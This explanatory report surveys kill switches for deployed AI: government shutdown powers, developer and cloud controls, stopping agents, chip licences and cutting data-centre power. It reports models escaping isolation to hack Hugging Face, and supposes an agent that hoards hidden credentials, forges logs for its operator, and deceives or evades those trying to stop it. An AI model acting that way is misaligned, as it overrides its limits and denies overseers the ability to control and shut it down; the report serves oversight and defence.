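# Government shutdown powers and kill switches for deployed AI models

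## What it means to switch off a deployed model

An AI kill switch is any means of stopping or limiting an AI model that people are already using. Stopping a model takes actions by its developer, the cloud providers that rent out servers, the data centres that house those servers and the operators of the networks between them, so no single button can do it. A government may order some or all of these parties to act. In June 2026 a US order took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. In July two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and in November California's government recommended a shutdown power for the state.

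Frazier (2026) complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would trigger one, what it would shut off or when to use it. What a switch can shut off depends on how a model runs.

### How a deployed model runs

A trained model is a file containing a long list of numbers, the model weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The file does nothing by itself. To get an answer, someone has to load the weights onto chips in a server and run the calculation, which engineers call inference. A popular model runs as many copies of the file at once, often in several data centres. Unplugging one server stops the work on that server, but the other copies keep running.

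Most people use hosted models, which they reach through a website, an app or another company's software. The weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Several companies may stand between the developer and the user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which offer models or applications built on them to end users. A hospital might buy a software firm's application, which sends each request to a cloud provider running a developer's weights. Of these four, the hospital has the least control. Goryachev points out on a personal blog that a customer can stop an AI product only within its own integration, by revoking the product's credentials and taking it offline internally, because the underlying model belongs to someone else.

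Some copies run outside the developer's control. A developer may license a model's weights to a firm that modifies them and runs them on servers the firm leases. It may also publish the weights, making the model open-weight, so that anyone can download and run it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a given model are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have trained it.

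Agents complicate shutdown further. An agent is a model connected to tools and accounts so that it can carry out tasks with little supervision, such as sending email, moving files or writing and running programs. Stopping inference prevents the agent from taking further steps but does not undo those it has already taken, and a program it started or a password it created may keep working. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used accounts and credentials that their operators did not know about.

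Even so, an ordinary hosted model is not hard to stop. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same globally almost impossible.

### From one blocked account to a full shutdown

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a fraudster all use the same hosted model. The hospital's doctors use it to draft discharge letters. The bank runs it as an agent that sorts thousands of suspicious payments an hour. The fraudster has a paid account and uses it to write messages in the bank's style and code fake login pages. The developer has at least seven ways to respond, and they affect these three users differently.

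| Measure | What happens | Hospital | Bank | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | All inference stops, with no planned return | Doctors write the letters themselves until the hospital buys another system | Staff sort payments until the bank rebuilds its agent on another model | Moves to another model |
| Suspension | The model, or some users' access to it, stops for a time | Doctors write the letters themselves for some days | A backlog of payments builds up | Waits, or moves to another model |
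| Throttling | The model runs with less speed, less computing power or fewer users | Letters take longer | The agent cannot keep up | Barely notices, having few requests to make |
| Cutting off one account | One customer loses access | No effect | No effect | Loses access until a new account opens |
| Disabling one capability | The developer removes one function, here the coding of web pages | No effect | No effect, unless the agent uses that function | Can still write the messages |
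| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the current one | Doctors must check the letters afresh | Engineers must retest the agent | Stops only if the earlier version is too weak for the job |
| Market recall | The developer stops supplying the model, and customers return or disable the copies they hold | As in a shutdown | As in a shutdown, and the bank must delete any copy on its own servers | Keeps any copy already in hand |

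The broad measures hurt the hospital and the bank most, because both have built their work around one model, while the fraudster can move the same scheme to another model in an afternoon. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) therefore urges organisations to plan for a shutdown.

Suspending a single account leaves other users unaffected, but the developer must know which account a fraudster is using. If the fraudster is using a login stolen from a bank, suspending the account also cuts off the bank. Some controls can target less than a whole account. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, everything a company is running.

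### Three things called a kill switch

In public debate, "kill switch" can mean a control the developer operates, a legal power to order the developer to use that control, or a switch the state operates itself. Only the developer's control is in routine use today.

OpenAI's procedures are an example of developer control. The company overhauled them after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI has not yet reached its goal of fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Companies decide for themselves whether to use such controls, and Vermeer doubts they would do so readily, since a shutdown would lose them customers and help their competitors.

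That doubt is the main argument for giving officials the legal power to order a shutdown, which the company then carries out. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. According to Goryachev, the article applies from 2 August 2026. The United States has no statute written for the purpose, and its government relied on existing law for its June 2026 order. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but on 26 November its sponsor was still trying to get it passed before the new Congress arrives in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

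A government shutdown order can address only some of the reasons a model might keep running. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons the usual controls might not stop a system: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree in time that control is lost. A legal power can compel an unwilling developer, and a clear procedure might shorten the disagreement, but an order doesn't help a developer that has lost the means to comply. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the bill in Congress would still depend on the cooperation of private companies.

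A switch operated by the government itself would remove that dependence, but it exists only as a proposal. Most versions put the control in the chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a 2024 design in which each AI chip carries a cryptographic licence that a regulator renews periodically and can revoke remotely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar operating licence the same year. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip should stop working unless it receives a signal from the authorities each minute. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that governments need their own switch because a regulator might have to stop several companies at once, and reaching the right people at each could take hours or days.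 HotHardware raises the concern that hackers would also want control of the switch.

### Who can pull which plug

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most useful classification of the practical options. It sorts them by intervention level, meaning the layer at which someone stops the model. The levels range from the hardware and buildings a model needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the parties with technical control at that level who would have to carry out an order.

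Someone other than the developer often controls the switch. Colgan and colleagues list several parties who might have to act. A developer can shut down its model, and a cloud provider can revoke credentials. A data centre operator can close the facility, internet carriers can cut its connections, and a utility can cut its power. An order that reaches only the developer leaves the others free to carry on as before.

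Interventions at the same level can be more or less drastic. At the network level, an operator can block one internet address or disconnect a great many. At the physical level, a technician can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore want officials to establish, before issuing an order, where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. Contact details are easy to overlook, but someone needs a working phone number for the right engineer at a company that may never have dealt with the government before.

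### Why anyone would want to stop a model

The answers to those questions differ with the kind of trouble. Governments and developers have three main situations in view.

Loss of control is the scenario that most people imagine. Colgan and colleagues use RAND's definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The standard example is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not yet gone on sale. Cutting off customers would not have stopped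 the incident, and a shutdown law limited to models in public use would not have covered it.

In cases of misuse, the model carries out a person's harmful request. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers the most serious cases, in which people outside any government use a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards it covers for deployed models include monitoring and access control. Misuse is usually easier to interrupt than loss of control, because someone still runs the system and can be ordered to intervene.

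A government may instead object to a model's foreign users because of who or where they are. The model may be working as intended, and the users may be breaking no law of their own. The natural remedy is to suspend only those users, but the developer must first identify them. This can be difficult because a foreign citizen may be in a domestic office and a user abroad can route traffic through a domestic server. A developer that cannot sort its users quickly may have to suspend everyone.

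Feldgoise and colleagues write that filtering internet addresses, restricting access, blocking the software that connects the model to its tools, or disconnecting particular chips may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. They write that an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader interventions at once, by owners who have to coordinate, and that the danger may justify more disruption to everyone else.

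### From the factory floor to "full shutdown"

The idea of a kill switch comes from industry. Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Nitzberg told Hall that one big switch shuts off all the machines in a factory, but he called the switch for AI "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality." A factory has one site and one operator, and its engineers have worked out in advance how to stop it safely. It is less obvious how to safely stop a model that hospitals and banks rely on.

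The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed in August 2024 but did not become law, applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and describe in writing the conditions for using it. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, including modified copies. It covered only those the developer controlled, so it excluded a copy on a stranger's computer. The developer would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

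The bill separately required companies running large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's resources for training or running models if the customer used enough computing power to train a model of that size. In CSET's later terms, the bill covered two intervention owners. It gave no official a dedicated power to order a shutdown, though the state's Attorney General could sue over violations and ask a court for an injunction.

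News outlets such as Michigan Public (2024) called the duty a "kill switch". Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His veto message did not mention shutdown. In November 2026 he backed a stronger version of the idea. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They are not yet law.

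## How developers and cloud providers can stop a model

The shutdown protocols recommended by California's government would have to cover every stage at which a company can interrupt a hosted model. A request from the bank in the earlier example passes through five.

### The path of one request

The bank's software sends the details of a suspicious payment over the internet with an API key, a long secret string that identifies the customer. The developer's service looks up the key and checks that the account is in good standing. The request then reaches a gateway, a program that counts each customer's requests, enforces limits and screens the text for prohibited uses. A router reads the name of the requested model and picks an inference server that has a copy loaded. If the server's answer is an instruction to use a tool, such as one that looks up the payee's history, other software carries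 out the instruction and sends the result back to the model as a new request. An agent may repeat this loop dozens of times for one payment.

| Stage | What the operator can cut | How soon the cut works | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | An account or a single key | Seconds, or longer where servers remember an earlier approval | Requests already past the check, and the customer's other keys |
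| Gateway | A pattern of use, or requests above a limit | Seconds to minutes, once every gateway has the new rule | Requests that the rule fails to match |
| Router | The path to one version of a model | Seconds to minutes | Answers in progress, and all other models |
| Inference servers | Every running copy | Seconds if the operator kills them, hours if it lets long sessions finish | The stored weights, and copies on other companies' servers |
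| Tools | One tool, or the password it uses | Seconds for new uses | Anything the tool has already started |

The times are rough orders of magnitude for web services in general.

The order in which engineers remove the parts of a deployment matters. Akka's *Removing deployments*, part of the manual for a product that hosts models, describes removing the routes first, then the running deployments, then the resources they depended on, so that no new requests arrive at servers that are about to disappear. Hosting software also tends to keep a minimum number of copies running and to replace any that fail, so if an engineer only kills a copy, another may start in its place. The cloud company Gcore's stop command overrides that minimum and reduces the number of copies to zero. The deployment then handles no new requests or queued messages until someone restarts it by hand.

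In Akka's product, keys remain after an engineer deletes the route they were issued for. If the engineer later rebuilds the route under the same name, every key ever issued for it works again. An operator who wants to keep a fraudster out after the service returns has to remember to revoke the fraudster's key separately.

### Stopping less than everything

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a separate API token for each application, with no more access than the application needs. If a bank does this, the developer can cut off the bank's faulty payment agent and leave its customer-service chatbot running. If all the bank's software shares one token, cutting off the agent also stops the chatbot.

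*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early account of how a developer might combine such measures. In one of its scenarios, a company raises the number of requests that customers can make each hour. Agents built on its model become practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy firms, which it must have approved before the incident for the plan to work. It warns the other customers by email and contacts any safety-critical ones it had missed to discuss moving them to other systems. The limit stays in place for several months while the company identifies the attackers.

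To block a pattern of use or a single capability, a developer needs software that recognises it. The software makes mistakes, so it blocks some harmless work and misses some harmful work. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that probably no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak (a way of getting past its safeguards). The company relies on monitoring to catch and shut down the attacks that succeed.

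Developers and cloud providers can't tell a user's nationality at any stage, because an API key identifies only the paying account. When the US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but left its others running. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality.

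Operators can roll back a model by routing traffic to an earlier version. In a "blue-green" release, as described in Modular's handbook on running models, engineers keep the old and new versions running side by side and switch traffic to the new one after checking it. Switching back is a small change while the old version is still running. If the operator has reassigned the old version's chips, engineers first have to find new capacity and load the old weights. Customers may also find the older model a poor substitute. A writer at ServeTheHome, a site about servers, was using Fable 5 in a software-development workflow when the model went offline, and had found the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less accurate at the same work.

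### Why agents are harder to stop than chats

Stopping inference ends a chat, but work that an agent has already started can continue in other companies' systems. If the bank's agent has told a payment processor to release a held payment at six o'clock and the developer stops the model at five, the payment still goes out at six.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list what can remain after an agent is stopped, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, credentials the agent has passed on and reservations with outside providers. They also explain why the usual signs of a successful stop prove little. A cancellation receipt shows only that a remote system accepted the request, and a program's exit shows only that this one program ended. Revoking a token, a temporary credential, disables that token, but other tokens created from it may still work,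 and operations that another company has already accepted may continue.

Zhu and Wang propose stopping an agent in three steps. First, the operator voids the agent's original authorisation, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Each outside service then blocks further actions under the old authorisation and reports what it accepted before the block. Finally, the operator compares the reports, because two services can both truthfully report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. In simulated tests, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task, and also when it voided the authorisation without blocks at the outside services, but adding the blocks stopped it. The scheme depends on outside services agreeing to take part, and Zhu and Wang concede that they cannot certify a stop at a service that offers no way to query or block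 actions.

The frameworks that developers use to build agents can also fail to stop an action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small scripted workflows without a model. In all six, Khan could cancel a task and receive confirmation, yet the task's action still took effect. In five, a tool running on a separate thread, a parallel strand of the same program, kept running after the cancellation. In three of those five, Khan also tried a tool written so that the framework could interrupt it, and it stopped.

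Pausing an agent also failed to stop all of its actions. Five of the frameworks let an operator require human approval before a sensitive action. In all five, a second action launched in the same step went ahead while the first was waiting for approval. Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did.

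It is less clear how often this matters in practice. The failure occurs only if the model launches both actions together. On tasks Khan wrote to make that possible, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and one DeepSeek model never did. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time. Khan ranks the cancellation fault as less serious than the leaking pause because it affects only the action in progress. Routing every action through an outside gate blocked all the failures and added about a millisecond to each change, but this works only if no action can bypass the gate.

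Agents can also launch other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an operator terminates a supervising agent and its sub-agents keep working unseen. It recommends that the stop signal pass down the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal, in which revoking the parent agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, so the stop would not depend on the sub-agents' cooperation. However, Zhu and Wang point out that cutting off the whole tree of agents can stop a shared agent that is also doing legitimate work for someone else. It also comes too late for jobs that another company has already accepted.

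The agent also has accounts on other systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity. If only the session is ended, other systems may still list the agent as registered and trusted, which leaves a dormant way back in. Removing the identity means deleting it from the organisation's central login system, cancelling its credentials and taking it off every access list. For the payment agent, the bank would have to do this, since the developer does not run the bank's login system.

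Stopping an agent suddenly can itself do harm. If the agent has debited one account but not yet credited another, someone has to find and repair the gap. Restarting is also risky. Khan found that LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, reruns an interrupted step from the beginning, so a payment made earlier in that step could go out twice. Three of the other frameworks record completed work and do not repeat it. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is hopeless without company policies settled in advance.

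### When another company runs the weights

A developer controls the identity check, gateway, router and inference servers only when it serves the model itself, and many customers buy through an intermediary. If a reseller forwards requests to the developer's servers, the developer can still stop the model, but it may see only one large account and be unable to tell a hospital from a fraudster. If a cloud provider runs the weights on its own servers, the developer may have to ask the provider to stop the model. If the model runs on the customer's own machines, the customer has to switch it off.

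Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about this loss of control. The Trump administration suggested that the company might tamper with its AI tools during a war. According to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, replied in a court filing that Anthropic "does not have the access required to disable the technology" once the military is running it. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the company repeated this to a federal appeals court in April. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company told the court it also cannot see how the military uses the model, and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

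Anthropic had an interest in making this claim, since the government was arguing the opposite. But the claim is plausible for a classified network, which an outside company cannot normally reach. A defence official told Defense One (2026) that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on cloud networks powered by Amazon, the largest supplier to the Pentagon's main cloud programme. An order to stop those copies of Claude would probably have to go to the military, and perhaps to Amazon.

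O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to models whose developer, or another supplier, keeps control of access. They advised developers to be careful with partners that hold the weights, and to write the right to restrict service into their contracts. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith describes customers also asking suppliers for contract terms that let them stop an AI system that misbehaves. She adds that large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on AI functions in software they already use, in which case they can't ask for those functions to be stopped.

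### How long the last one per cent takes

Suppose a developer decides to stop a model with 10,000 running copies, and 99% of them stop within five minutes. How long the remaining 100 keep running depends on where they are.

In this hypothetical case, a developer decides to stop a model that has 100 copies running. Of these, 55 are on the developer's servers, in the middle of agent sessions. The developer lets open sessions finish to avoid leaving tasks half done. No session can last more than an hour, and one ends each minute. Another 35 copies run at a reseller whose systems fetch the list of permitted models every four hours and last did so just before the decision. The last ten are in a customer's building, where nobody reads the developer's message until the next morning.

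| Time since the decision | Developer | Reseller | Customer's building | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55 | 35 | 10 | 100 |
| 30 minutes | 30 | 35 | 10 | 75 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the five-minute mark, the 100 copies run for a combined total of about 310 hours, nearly half of it from the ten in the customer's building. Cutting the session limit to 30 minutes would reduce that total by only about 20 hours, while having the reseller fetch the list every half hour would reduce it by about 120. The developer could also end its 55 sessions immediately, leaving up to 55 tasks unfinished. That would be sensible if the model were attacking something but hard to justify in a paperwork dispute.

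The 99% figure includes only the copies the developer knows about. It also doesn't show whether the copy causing the trouble is among the 9,900 that stopped or the 100 that did not. Proving that takes separate tests.

### What to keep after a stop

A developer that deletes a model's weights cannot reverse a mistaken shutdown, and nobody can rerun the model to find out why it misbehaved. Keeping the logs matters as much, because they show which customers a fault affected, what the agents did with their tools and which credentials someone still has to revoke. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to determining the root cause, scope and impact of a safety incident, which would be very hard without the weights and logs.

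Keeping the weights takes little effort. Akka's teardown, for example, leaves the cached weights in place unless the operator adds an instruction to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues count destroying a model and its components as a form of shutdown, and a developer might choose it for fear that someone would steal or restart the model. Storing the weights under strict access controls would reduce that risk without destroying the evidence. For agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that an operator can withdraw an agent's authority without deleting the record of what it did.

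Keeping logs is more awkward because they contain customers' data. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs" with customers. The ServeTheHome writer had been careful about what to use the model for because of this policy. Thirty days is also short for an investigation. Unless someone suspends deletion, the logs from the day of a shutdown could be gone a month later.

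### What developers have promised and done

Developers can withdraw a model but have promised little about when they would. Anthropic's promises used to be firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2025 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling".

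Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Outside the scenarios listed in the policy, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". That wording does not specify any finding that would require Anthropic to withdraw a released model, and a regulator could not enforce it.

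OpenAI's clearest commitments apply before release. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For incidents after release, it promises in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that response teams will investigate and, if necessary, act to mitigate and contain them, but it does not specify when containment would mean withdrawing the model. The closest it comes to a trigger is a record of why it considers a model's risks acceptable, which includes foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. A regulator with access to the record could use those conditions as reasons to reconsider a release.

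OpenAI may change these rules soon. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It also reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

METR, which evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists capability thresholds as a shared element. A threshold marks the point at which a model could pose severe risk and needs new safeguards. The threshold alone does not determine what happens if the developer finds out after release that a model has crossed it.

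Developers sometimes restrict access without a government order. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is some evidence against Vermeer's doubt that companies would use a switch that loses them customers. However, Anthropic cited the decision as proof of its loyalty to American interests, and all other customers kept access to the model.

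In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused access to an entire internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, after the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. The company wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. It could do this with little disruption because the model was in limited internal use and no outside customers depended on it.

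## Stopping a model through chips, data centres, networks and electricity

OpenAI could pause its internal model because the company controlled the software that ran it. If a developer has lost that control, or refuses to use it, someone else has to act on the equipment: the chips, the building that houses them, its internet cables or its electricity supply.

### A chip that needs permission to run

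Chips appeal to regulators because, unlike a file of weights, they are hard to copy or hide. The 2024 paper that proposed revocable chip licences, to which someone from OpenAI contributed, describes AI hardware as detectable, excludable (a supplier can withhold it) and quantifiable. According to HotHardware, the paper also describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated, so a rule imposed on a few manufacturers would cover most of the world's AI chips.

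A licence scheme would work roughly as follows. The manufacturer builds a small security processor into each chip and stores two keys in it. One is a secret key that identifies the chip, and the other is used to verify the regulator's signature. The chip's owner sends the regulator a request signed with the secret key. If the regulator approves, it returns a signed licence that names the chip and sets a limit, either a date or an amount of computation. The security processor checks the signature and lets the chip run until it reaches the limit. Without a new licence, the chip then stops or becomes too slow to be useful for large models.

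The regulator stops a chip by declining to renew its licence. This doesn't require sending a command, so an owner can't avoid the shutdown by disconnecting the chip from the internet. The drawback is that chips keep running until their licences expire. If licences last 24 hours and chips renew at random times of day, half of them are still running 12 hours after the regulator stops issuing licences. Nitzberg's version, with a signal every minute, would cut the delay to a minute, but a two-minute fault at the regulator would stop every chip in the scheme.

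With remote disabling, by contrast, the chip runs indefinitely unless it receives a signed stop command. An outage at the regulator therefore doesn't stop the chip. A command takes effect as soon as it arrives, but an uncooperative owner, or an AI agent that had taken over the data centre's network, could block it.

With either method, the regulator has to know which chips are running the model. A security processor can't easily tell one set of weights from another, and stopping a chip also stops everything else running on it.

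Some of the technology that a government kill switch could use is already in products. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a factory-installed key that lets it prove its identity to a remote computer. But in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia wrote that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one. Renewable government licences for AI chips remain a proposal.

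### Checking where a chip is

Congress has put more effort into locating chips than into shutting them down, because its main worry is smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced, would require location checks on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that chipmakers would have to report suspected diversion and that the Commerce Department would study further methods.

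The most discussed location check measures how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key.

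This method has reached the prototype stage. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports a demonstration on H100 chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was building optional software that would let customers see where their own chips are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) might not require manufacturers to provide even that, because it also accepts periodic on-site audits and an American company's certification that it still controls the chips.

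The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks on 15 July, said that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it, though much could still change. Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in the defence bill as of 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

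None of the duties in the Chip Security Act would let anyone turn a chip off. Location records could still help in an emergency by showing which buildings hold enough chips to run a large model, but not which one is running the model that needs to be stopped. They might also reveal little about data centres inside the United States, since the bill is aimed at exports.

The main objection, made by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that mandatory location features would create new vulnerabilities in American chips, and so in the systems that run on them, including those of allied countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that timing-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It adds that officials could approve more exports if they could check where the chips went.

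That reply deals with spying better than with hacking. The location check needs only a signature and a clock. An attacker who defeated it could lie about where a chip is but would not automatically gain a way to stop the chip. But any new code in a chip can contain mistakes, and the hacking objection gets much stronger if the chip also accepts stop commands, because anyone who stole the key for signing those commands could turn off every chip that obeyed them.

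### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Without a switch in the chips, officials depend on the companies that run the equipment. In a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues arrange the available responses as a series of steps, with the most costly and least precise last.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
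| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on equipment the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compel others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Someone misses a connection, or the legal power proves unsuitable |
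| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues focus their case for a power cut on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware, where officials would still feel bound by the law. If a system threatened civilisation, they suggest, people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

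In the example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's weights and adapts them for commercial hacking work. It runs the agent on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its servers, so the developer cannot shut it down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them to revoke. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. The agent feeds the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing.

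The invented case has an ordinary starting point, but its assumption that the agent stays put is less certain. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before officials can detect it and issue an order, and that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. An agent with access to hundreds of organisations could hide a copy of its weights in many places but would have fewer places to run them, since a hospital's ordinary computers could probably not run a frontier model at a useful speed. A power cut therefore makes most sense against a model that needs a lot of specialised hardware.

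Colgan and colleagues also warn that the steps on the ladder may not fail independently. A capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise stop it, or interfere with the computers that would carry out their order. If every earlier step fails at once, the system may have deliberately caused the failures.

The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent runs, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. In the example, finding the agent could take a long time because its victims would see attacks coming from other computers it had broken into, and an investigator would have to trace those back to the leased servers. The firm's invoices would help only once someone suspected the firm.

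### Switching off the servers in one building

The data centre operator usually has the most precise physical control. In a shared facility, the operator provides space, cooling, electricity and network connections, while customers install or lease the servers. The operator may not know what software a customer is running, but it can cut the power to that customer's racks. Many facilities have power strips that staff can switch off remotely. In others, a technician can unplug the cables.

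An operator can stop the servers by breaking the circuit at the rack, because electricity from the grid, the batteries and the generators reaches the servers through the same final connections. If a utility disconnects the building from outside, the batteries and generators can still power the servers.

Cutting the power to one of a large cloud provider's buildings may not stop an AI agent, because the hosting software could restart it in another building unless the provider also cancels the customer's jobs.

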